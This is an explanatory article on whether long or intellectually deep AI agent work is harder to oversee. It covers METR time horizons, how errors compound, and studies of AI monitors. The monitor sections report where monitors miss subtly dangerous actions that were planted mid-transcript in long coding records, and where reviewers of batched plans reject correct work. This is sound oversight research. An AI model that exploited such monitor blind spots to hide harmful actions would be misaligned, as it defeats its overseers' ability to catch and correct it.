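# Is AI work harder to oversee when it is long or when it is intellectually deep?

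## Long tasks, deep tasks and what it means to check them

Oversight of AI means judging what an AI system does or proposes to do, and acting on that judgement. The reviewer may be a person or another AI system. There is more to review as AI agents spread. These are systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running programs and searching the web, with little human help. An agent leaves behind a transcript, the full record of its reasoning, its actions and the results its tools returned. A monitor is an AI reviewer that reads transcripts and flags problems. Oversight gets harder when a task has so many simple steps that the reviewer runs out of time or attention, or when the work fits on a page but only an expert can tell whether it is correct.

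A reviewer's verdict affects both how a model is trained and what happens when it is used. In training, the developer has a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The verdict is the score, so a reviewer who passes a flawed answer trains the model to produce more like it. Developers can reward the final result alone (outcome supervision) or the intermediate steps (process supervision). In use, the verdict determines whether the work goes ahead, such as whether new code enters a product or an agent may delete a database. Some teams set checkpoints, planned points at which work stops until a reviewer approves it. An error missed in use causes damage directly, and the damage may be impossible to undo.

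Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker reviewer judge the work of a more capable system. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* focuses on an AI that takes too many actions to check closely, rather than the usual picture of an AI whose actions no human could understand. A person could understand each action after enough study, but nobody has time to study every one that much. Suppose a developer tells an agent to fix a bug, and the agent submits a set of code changes. The reviewer must rate the changes and find out whether they open a security hole, which takes some knowledge of the code base, the tests the agent added and the purpose of the fix. A person can learn all this, but doing so for every change would take too many hours.

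On this view, length and depth both increase the resources needed to check the work, which seems right for AI systems not far above human ability. Ten people can divide up a long record and read it in a tenth of the time, but ten novices can't replace the expert needed to check deep work.

### Duration, depth and checkability

Task duration can be measured in skilled human working time, agent steps, or tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write). A task can be long by one measure and short by another, since an agent may write in one go a program that a human would build up over twenty attempts. Intellectual depth is how much expertise and connected reasoning a person needs to judge whether the work is right. Checkability is how easily and reliably someone can test a result without redoing the work or fully understanding it. The four tasks below show that these properties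 can vary independently. Their durations are rough guesses.

| Task | Duration (skilled human working time) | Depth | Checkability | What the reviewer must read | What the reviewer must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a function across 2,000 files | Two working days by hand, at half a minute a file | Low | High: a search finds leftovers of the old name, and automated tests find most breakages | 2,000 small edits, or the output of the search and the tests | Both names and the basics of the programming language |
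| A one-page proof | An afternoon, for a modest theorem | High | Low in ordinary prose, high in a formal language that a computer can check | One page | The branch of mathematics, well enough to notice a step that does not follow |
| A year-long research programme | About 2,000 hours | High | Low: a wrong conclusion may take years to surface | Plans, code, data, abandoned experiments, papers | The field, its methods, and which questions deserved the effort |
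| A spelling correction | Seconds | Low | High: a dictionary settles it | One sentence | How to spell the word |

The proof stays just as deep when its author rewrites it in a formal language, but checking its steps then takes almost no effort. The reviewer only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Similarly, a good test suite spares the reviewer from checking nearly all of the 2,000 edits in the renaming job, even though the job is just as long. The research programme has no comparable shortcut because much of it consists of fuzzy tasks, such as choosing which experiment to run next. These tasks have no clear criteria of success, and competent experts may disagree on them.

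### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurements of how long a task AI systems can manage come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the method with 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

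METR first estimates how long each task takes a human. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. The participants have no prior context for the task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and would probably take less time for someone who knows the code.

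Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They found that 29% of the task times are experts' estimates, used because METR had no valid human timings for those tasks. Human timings were scarcest among the longest tasks. METR had timed humans on five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

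Next, each AI agent attempts every task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *p*(*t*) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes, the curve is

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where α reflects the agent's ability and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by β. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With invented values α = 4.8 and β = 0.6, that gives 2^8 = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The 80% horizon of the same agent is about 52 minutes. Two parameters fix the entire curve, so an agent's results on very easy tasks can shift its estimated horizon on hard ones.

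The estimates have climbed quickly. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. In January 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). An interval that wide means the suite was running out of tasks hard enough for the model to fail. On 8 May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. According to a note on modelling assumptions from METR (2026), no task in that suite took a human more than 30 hours. Without enough long tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which success drops to a half.

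METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press article citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a human work week, doubling every 3.6 months. It also notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates. The longer tasks make a figure so far beyond the old 16-hour line possible, but it is best read as an order of magnitude.

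The trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the earlier human timings and found that counting the failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

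### Why the horizon mixes length with difficulty

METR's time horizon doesn't measure length alone, so we can't use it to isolate how length affects oversight. METR defines a task as a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, the renaming job is a half-minute task done 2,000 times, and it could never appear at the long end of METR's scale. The long end instead includes work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. The long tasks in the suite are therefore also connected tasks, and METR itself describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty.

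Even within the suite, human time does not track difficulty evenly. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI systems than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

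Tasks of similar length also differ sharply in how reliably AI completes them. METR found that, among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the outcomes depended on something other than length. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the data. In 83% of the pairings of an AI system with a task, every run ended the same way, while a model based on human time alone would predict about 60%.

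Outside software, the link can weaken further. In a list of the measure's limits for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software, partly because the models are poor at visual perception. That kind of perception takes a human almost no time and no expertise.

The horizon also describes work that is easy to check, because all the tasks in the 228-task suite are scored automatically. The November update added open-ended work, and the models did worse on it. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They had still improved on the design task,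 from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest.

How useful a given success rate is also depends on how easily the work can be checked. If a test reliably exposes failures, an agent that succeeds half the time is useful, because its user can discard the bad attempts and run it again. But according to Kwa's list, some work that is hard to verify and has to be reliable may need a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating.

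### A relay test for depth

In April 2026, a commenter on a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about agents on very large, easily checked software tasks suggested a sharper way to separate depth from length. The commenter proposed asking how many hours, *T*, each person would need to work for an unlimited supply of people to solve the task, if nobody could work on it for longer than *T*. The work would be like a relay in which each person leaves notes for the next and never returns. On this measure, a task's depth is the smallest *T* that still lets the relay finish.

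The renaming job can be split into stints of a minute. A proof that takes an afternoon to find may need one person to work on it for most of that afternoon, so a short task can have a longer minimum stint than one that takes two days. For the software projects under discussion, the commenter guessed that the minimum stint was a few days or a week, even though the whole job would take one person months or a year. Greenblatt thought this plausible and proposed limiting total labour to about 100 times what the task would normally need. Without a limit, an endless supply of people could finish the task by trial and error, and we would learn little from its minimum stint.

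The test ignores expertise. Mathematicians and clerks would need very different stints to complete the same proof, so any value of *T* must specify who is in the relay. The test also concerns doing the work, while a reviewer only has to judge it, and some answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. A better test for oversight would put the reviewers in the relay and measure how long each must stay with the work for the team to reach a sound verdict. A value of *T* for people may also not apply to AI systems, which Greenblatt considers unusually good at picking up a project from written notes.

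### Scoring a reviewer

We can compare how well reviewers judge long and deep work by their informedness. This is the catch rate (the share of real errors that a reviewer flags) minus the false alarm rate (the share of sound work that the reviewer flags). A perfect reviewer scores 1, one whose flags are unrelated to the errors scores 0, and one who flags sound work at a higher rate than flawed work scores below 0.

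For example, a reviewer checking 100 pieces of work, 20 of them flawed, might flag 16 of the flawed pieces and 8 of the 80 sound ones. The catch rate is 80%, the false alarm rate is 10%, and the informedness, the difference between them, is 0.7. A second reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right about 80 of the 100 pieces, not far below the first reviewer's 88, but has an informedness of 0. Flagging everything also scores 0, as does tossing a coin, on average.

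All of this assumes that someone knows which pieces are flawed. Experimenters often plant the errors themselves, which is easy in the renaming job but hard in a research programme, where experts may disagree about what counts as an error. Informedness also gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, which a reviewer guarding a hospital's records would not do. It also doesn't show how much work the flags create. If only 10 pieces in 1,000 are flawed, the first reviewer, with the same two rates, catches 8 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so somebody has to check 107 flags to find those 8.

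## How errors build up over a long task

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, and nobody repairs errors, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right does so about 90% of the time.

By the same formula, the chance of success falls to *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. An agent reaches a 50% chance of failure after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that benchmarks of short questions can hide progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on such a benchmark, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

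The formula doesn't include intellectual depth, so errors can build up even when each step is as simple as an edit in the renaming job. With 99.9% accuracy over 2,000 files, that job ends with about two bad edits on average and has a 14% chance of ending with none. The bad edits don't harm the other files, and a search finds them. In connected work, though, one wrong step can ruin everything that depends on it.

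### A half-life for AI agents

Real work rarely divides into steps that anyone can count. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore measured progress through a task in minutes of human working time, as METR does. His model assumes that an agent has a constant hazard rate λ, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute, given that it has not failed already. If *S*(*t*) is the chance of still being on course after *t* minutes, then

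$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\lambda S, \qquad S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

If an agent fails at a constant rate, its chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task, and METR's 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks in a row, all of which have to succeed. A constant failure rate would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes.

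Under the model, the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) for any agent. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. These ratios can be tested against METR's data.

The best model when Ord wrote was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its ratio was 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. Later models fit less well. The table adds METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.5 figures are reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the Mythos Preview figures are from *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* (2026). The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 follows from an adjusted estimate in METR's note on modelling assumptions.

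| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio (a constant rate predicts 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | over 16 h | 3 h 6 min | below 0.19 |

Some of the shortfall comes from a mistake in METR's curve fitting. Until March 2026, it made every curve slightly too shallow, which lowered the 80% horizons. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fits slopes to METR's newer task suite. With these slopes, the ratio for Opus 4.5 rises to about 0.18, while the ratio for Opus 4.6 stays at 0.10. The ratios for the ten strongest models in that suite are between 0.10 and 0.25, all below 0.32.

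Two other distortions affect Opus 4.6 in particular. It sometimes fails very short tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, a ratio above 0.22. Errors in the human task times also flatten the curve. METR's rough correction for them gives a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. Neither change raises the ratio to the predicted value.

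### Why tasks of different difficulty flatten the curve

Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the rest of the gap, even if the agent fails at a constant rate within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls to 80% at about 40 minutes and to 50% at about three hours, so the ratio of the first time to the second is 0.22. If the half-life on the easier tasks is 100 hours instead, the ratio drops to 0.15. The ratio is low because failures on the hard tasks soon pull the average below 80%, but it then stays near 50% for a long time because the agent still succeeds at most of the easy ones.

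METR's data contain differences of this kind. For example, the GPT-5 agent was certain to succeed at some tasks and certain to fail at others of similar length. Ord raised the possibility of such differences in a footnote to his original paper.

Ord nevertheless changed his mind about the constant hazard rate in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), in which *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents become less likely to fail the further they get.

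Zhao shows that this doesn't follow. Results from a set of tasks, each attempted at a single length, mix how the risk changes during a task with how tasks differ from one another. With METR's type of curve, a falling, a constant and a rising hazard rate can all produce exactly the same curve whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is 0.10, well below that threshold.

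Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because its difficulty stays fixed. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data, and for nine of the ten strongest models the estimates suggested that the error rate rises during a task. When the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed on humans, the results were unclear for all ten. This interpretation also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiments, described below, include a case where the equivalent assumption fails.

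The half-life is still a useful rule of thumb for how success falls around the 50% horizon, but it's a poor guide to high reliability. According to Ord, the two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. Anyone deciding which tasks an agent can do without review needs to know the 99% horizon.

### What a small chance of recovery changes

So far, one error has meant failure. Agents do sometimes notice that a program crashes or a number looks wrong, and go back. A simple model of this has two states, on track and off track. At each step an agent that is on track slips with probability *e*, and an agent that is off track notices and repairs its error with probability *r*. If *a*ₙ is the chance of being on track after *n* steps, then

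$$a_{n+1} = (1-e)\,a_n + r\,(1-a_n), \qquad a_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

for an agent that starts on track. Without recovery, *r* = 0 and the formula reduces to the compounding formula, (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With any recovery at all, the chance levels off at *r*/(*e* + *r*) instead of falling to zero. The table uses a 1% chance of slipping at each step.

| Chance of repair per step | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
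|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |

If each step has a 5% chance of repairing an error, the error survives for 20 steps on average. Over 1,000 steps, that repair rate raises the chance of success from almost zero to five in six. The lowest repair rate in the table has little effect over 100 steps, so a test on short tasks could easily miss a difference in recovery that determines whether long tasks succeed.

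Some evidence suggests that AI systems have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. People may recover better still. In METR's data, humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate therefore predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but Ord notes that their success rate was still above 20%. That could be because people repaired their errors, or because some participants were stronger than others.

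Recovery from errors would on its own also flatten the success curve, so it could explain METR's low ratios instead of differences in task difficulty. But if tasks of the same length were equally hard and recovery were a matter of luck, repeated runs of one task should often end differently. Nguyen and Fithian found that they mostly end the same way, which suggests that difficulty has the larger influence.

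The model overstates how well agents recover from errors because it treats old errors as no harder to repair than new ones. After 300 steps of work based on a wrong assumption, an agent may have to redo all 300, and it can't restore a deleted database that nobody backed up. An agent may also need outside help to notice an error. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports that without external feedback, such as a failing test, models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves.

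### When a model sees its own mistakes

The two-state model also assumes that past errors do not make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task whose prompt contains a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The dictionary provides all the knowledge needed and the words determine the steps, so a failure can't come from missing facts or poor planning.

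With one word per turn and no reasoning before answering, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having gotten every total right. Larger models stayed correct for more turns, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which a constant error rate can't explain. One possible cause was the growing amount of text in the model's context, the material it takes into account when it answers. Another was that this text included the model's own wrong answers. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly,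 even if that total was wrong.

When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text matters. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect. But as the researchers put more errors into the history, the large models became less accurate too. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest it comes from training models to predict likely text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes contains another mistake. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but deleting the earlier turns from the context reduced it.

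Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer, behaved differently. The Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their history were all wrong or all correct. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than continue the pattern of earlier answers, and each turn starts without the thinking from earlier turns. In the traces they inspected, the models did not refer back to their previous answers.

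Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Models answering directly managed at most six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, these figures would mean about one error in 540 additions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 9,800 for GPT-5, a difference that would be hard to detect by testing single additions.

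These results come from 2025 models and a very artificial task. A sum can be split into parts and added in any order, and there is only one correct plan, whereas an agent fixing a bug chooses among many. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks, including web shopping and questions that require several tools. The finding on reasoning models may not apply to all long agent runs, since an agent often can't ignore its earlier conclusions because it has to build on them.

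### The same steps inside a longer task

In November 2026, Zhao found that reasoning models can still do worse on simple steps when they are part of a longer task. Each problem was a chain of small calculations, where each step multiplied the previous result by one listed number and then added another. The 24-step chain was the first half of the 48-step chain, so Zhao could compare how the same model did on the same 24 steps in the shorter and longer tasks.

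Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 32 percentage points lower when the chain continued to step 96 than when it ended at step 48.

This isn't self-conditioning, because a run counted as a success only if it had made no errors up to that point. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in the first model, where they added only 144 tokens, and about half in the second. Zhao could not tell whether the models had more trouble finding the right entry or lost accuracy over longer stretches of reasoning. Both are small open models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the strongest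 agents. But it is a reason to be careful with any estimate for a long task that compounds an error rate from short ones.

### What the reviewer inherits

A reviewer has more errors to find in a longer task, even when the agent recovers well. In the two-state model with a 1% slip rate and a 5% repair rate, a run of 1,000 steps contains about eight slips. A reviewer with an independent 80% chance of catching each slip has a 17% chance of catching all eight. The agent will have repaired most of them, but the reviewer still has to find out which ones, and whether any had lasting effects, such as a changed setting the agent never restored.

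An unrepaired error may occur many turns before its effects are noticed. Suppose a model in the running-total task misreads one number on turn 12 and makes no other mistake. Every total from then on is wrong by the same amount, yet each turn from 13 to 80 contains a correct look-up and a correct addition. A reviewer who compares turn 80 with turn 79 finds nothing wrong. Checking the final total reveals an error, but not where it occurred. Chen and colleagues see the same difficulty throughout research on long-running agents, where a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

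In the arithmetic, every step at least has a definite right answer. Suppose instead that an agent analysing a company's sales mistakes a column of euro amounts for dollars. It then converts currencies, compares regions and recommends closing an office, and each step follows from the one before. The reviewer can read the whole analysis carefully, find the reasoning sound, and approve a wrong recommendation. Spotting the mistake doesn't take much expertise, but the reviewer has to look at the original column, which may be hundreds of steps back.

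A confirmed intermediate result shortens this search and can also help the agent. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short chain. Zhao had the correct value because a program had computed every answer in advance. In ordinary work, someone has to confirm that the intermediate result is right, and the effort this takes affects how often it makes sense to stop and review.

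## What AI monitors miss in long records

Developers can leave much of this reading to AI monitors, which get through a long transcript in minutes and don't tire as people do. A monitor is usually an ordinary language model whose prompt describes the behaviour to look for, explains what counts as normal in that setting, and includes all or part of the transcript. The monitor returns a yes or no, a suspicion score, or the number of the step where the work went wrong. If it returns a score, the developer chooses a threshold for flagging a run, and lowering that threshold tends to raise both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

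A monitor can only judge what its prompt contains. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on a simulated customer-support desk by planting single faults in correct runs, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model that read only the customer's request and that reply flagged between 34% and 76% of each of these four kinds, but it flagged the fault-free versions of the same runs just as often, so its informedness (detection rate minus false-alarm rate) was zero.

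### Why longer records are harder to monitor

A language model draws on earlier text through attention, which gives every token a weight. The weights add up to one, so adding text leaves less weight for the text already there. If the token that reveals a harmful action gets 10,000 times as much weight as each other token, it has half of the total weight among 10,000 other tokens but only about 1.2% among 800,000. Real models combine many attention calculations and can learn to focus more sharply, so this example is a simplification.

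Models get worse at using text as the text gets longer. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Greg Kamradt tested this in November 2023 by hiding a sentence about San Francisco in a long document and asking a question that the sentence answered. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 both did worse with longer documents. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report from the database company Chroma, found declines even on deliberately simple tasks.

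Finding a planted fact in a long text doesn't make a model a good monitor, because a monitor isn't told in advance what signs of misbehaviour will look like. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4.1 mini found a planted fact every time, wherever it appeared in a million tokens of text. As a monitor, it missed many cases of misbehaviour in transcripts under 150,000 tokens, and it caught more when it read the same transcripts in pieces.

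Some errors also can't be detected from any single step, as when the agent in the sales example mistook euro amounts for dollars. A monitor catches such errors only if it connects steps that may be hundreds apart.

A monitor that judges every step separately has a different problem, which is that false alarms add up. If it wrongly flags a sound step with probability *f*, the chance that it flags a clean run of *n* steps at least once is

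$$F = 1-(1-f)^n$$

A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.5% per step flags about 92% of clean 500-step runs and raises an average of 2.5 flags per clean run. To flag only 5% of these runs, it would need a false alarm rate of about one in 10,000 steps. The 92% and one-in-10,000 figures assume that false alarms are independent. If they cluster in a few unusual runs, the monitor flags fewer runs, but someone still has to deal with the same number of flags.

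Showing that a monitor is this accurate takes a lot of clean data. A team would need about 30,000 clean steps with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000. In Mohammadi's tests, a monitor that checked each step flagged none of 100 clean runs, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6% per run. At that rate, if one run in 20 were faulty, almost half of the monitor's flags would be false.

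### Misses after 800,000 tokens of harmless work

Coding agents often produce transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens, while monitoring benchmarks have rarely gone beyond 100,000. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) tested monitors at the longer lengths. The researchers added harmless coding sessions before transcripts in which a coding agent does something subtly dangerous. The dangerous part stayed the same, so any change in detection came from the added text. The monitors were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the researchers adjusted the prompts until each model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

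After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, the monitors missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as when they saw only that action. These ratios depend heavily on the miss rate without the long record. A rise from 1% to 30% is the same thirtyfold increase as a rise from 3% to 90%, and a monitor that already misses half can at most double its misses.

Detection was worst when the action came in the middle. With 500,000 harmless tokens before it and 100,000 after, the catch rate without extended thinking fell to 5%. The rate for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking fell much less. Martin and Roger also planted conspicuous violations in a clean session, and none of the three models caught all of them in the long version.

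The added sessions were unrelated to the dangerous action, so the experiment separates the effect of text length from the effect of a longer task's complexity. It doesn't give a precise false alarm rate at each length, so we can't calculate how informedness changed.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, found that monitors also did worse on longer records of real coding sessions. The monitors had to point out a decision that the user should check, and the researchers knew which decision it was because the user had later objected to it. Averaged across three models, the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence 67% of the time in the shortest third of sessions (typically about 9,000 tokens) and 42% of the time in the longest third (typically about 86,000 tokens). Longer sessions may also involve harder decisions, so length may not explain the whole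 drop.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A monitor that knows a run failed may still be unable to find the cause. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave monitors failed runs and asked them to find the decisive error, the earliest step where a correct action would have let the run succeed. Existing methods, including asking leading models directly, found the exact step in 35–50% of short runs but in fewer than 15% of long ones.

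Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because a random guess is right one time in nine on a nine-step run but one time in 120 on a 120-step run. The longest runs also came from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, and human annotators agreed with each other less on those runs than on customer-service ones.

Longer runs also contain more errors that could be mistaken for the decisive one. In a sample of 50 failed runs, annotators found an average of 7.6 errors per run, only one of which was decisive. The agent later repaired 62% of the other errors, 7% had no effect on what followed, and 31% persisted to the end.

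### When longer reviews bring more false alarms

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, studied monitors that approve an agent's planned actions before it carries them out. They varied how many actions the monitor reviewed at once, from one to eight. Each review came in two versions that differed only in the last action, which was correct in one and wrong in the other. A wrong action might exchange an item for a variant the customer hadn't asked for, and the software would have accepted it. Six models judged plans in a simulated shop and a set of everyday apps. The table gives the shop results for two of the models.

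| Planned actions per review | Llama 3.3 70B: catch rate | False alarm rate | Informedness | Claude Opus 4.8: catch rate | False alarm rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% | 0.35 | 99% | 3% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 0.60 | 100% | 19% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.35 | 100% | 32% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | 0.11 | 100% | 74% | 0.26 |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 0.03 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

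All six models had their highest informedness at one or two actions in both settings, although catch rates were higher in longer reviews. At eight actions in the shop, every model rejected more than 90% of the correct plans. Informedness fell less in the apps, where Opus 4.8 went from 0.66 to 0.29. The shop had only 31 correct plans to test, so small differences there mean little, but a rise in rejections from 3% to 100% is far too large to be noise.

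The longer reviews contained fewer tokens, because planned actions have no results yet, so the amount of text didn't cause the rise in false alarms. A monitor looking at eight planned actions can't see what the first seven will return, so it can't tell whether the eighth makes sense. When the researchers gave Llama the results from a correct run, its false alarm rate at eight actions in the shop fell from 94% to 29%, and its informedness rose to 0.49. Meaningless padding of similar length had no such effect. In the apps, supplying the results removed only 38% of the rise in false alarms, and the rest has no clear explanation. The finding applies mainly to monitors that approve batches of actions in advance, since a monitor reading a finished transcript can see the results.

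Errors in the middle of a batch were also harder to catch than errors at the end. In batches of eight actions, the smallest model caught every error in the last position but only 24% of those in the fourth.

Monitors can also be too suspicious when they review finished transcripts. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened the records of an agent that makes bank transfers and had Claude models rate them for suspicion from 1 to 5. Once records passed 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave runs containing a violation almost the same average score as matching harmless runs. In records of more than 30,000 tokens, monitors could even rate harmless runs as more suspicious than harmful ones.

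On longer transcripts, Martin and Roger's monitors became more likely to miss harm, while these monitors became more likely to rate harmless work as suspicious. One possible reason is that Martin and Roger had tuned their prompts to keep false alarms rare. A threshold that works on short transcripts may be too high or too low for long ones.

### Problems that span several turns

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined the monitoring of a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The test conversations had five to nine customer turns. In one batch, the automatic check had caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. In another batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the check had flagged nothing.

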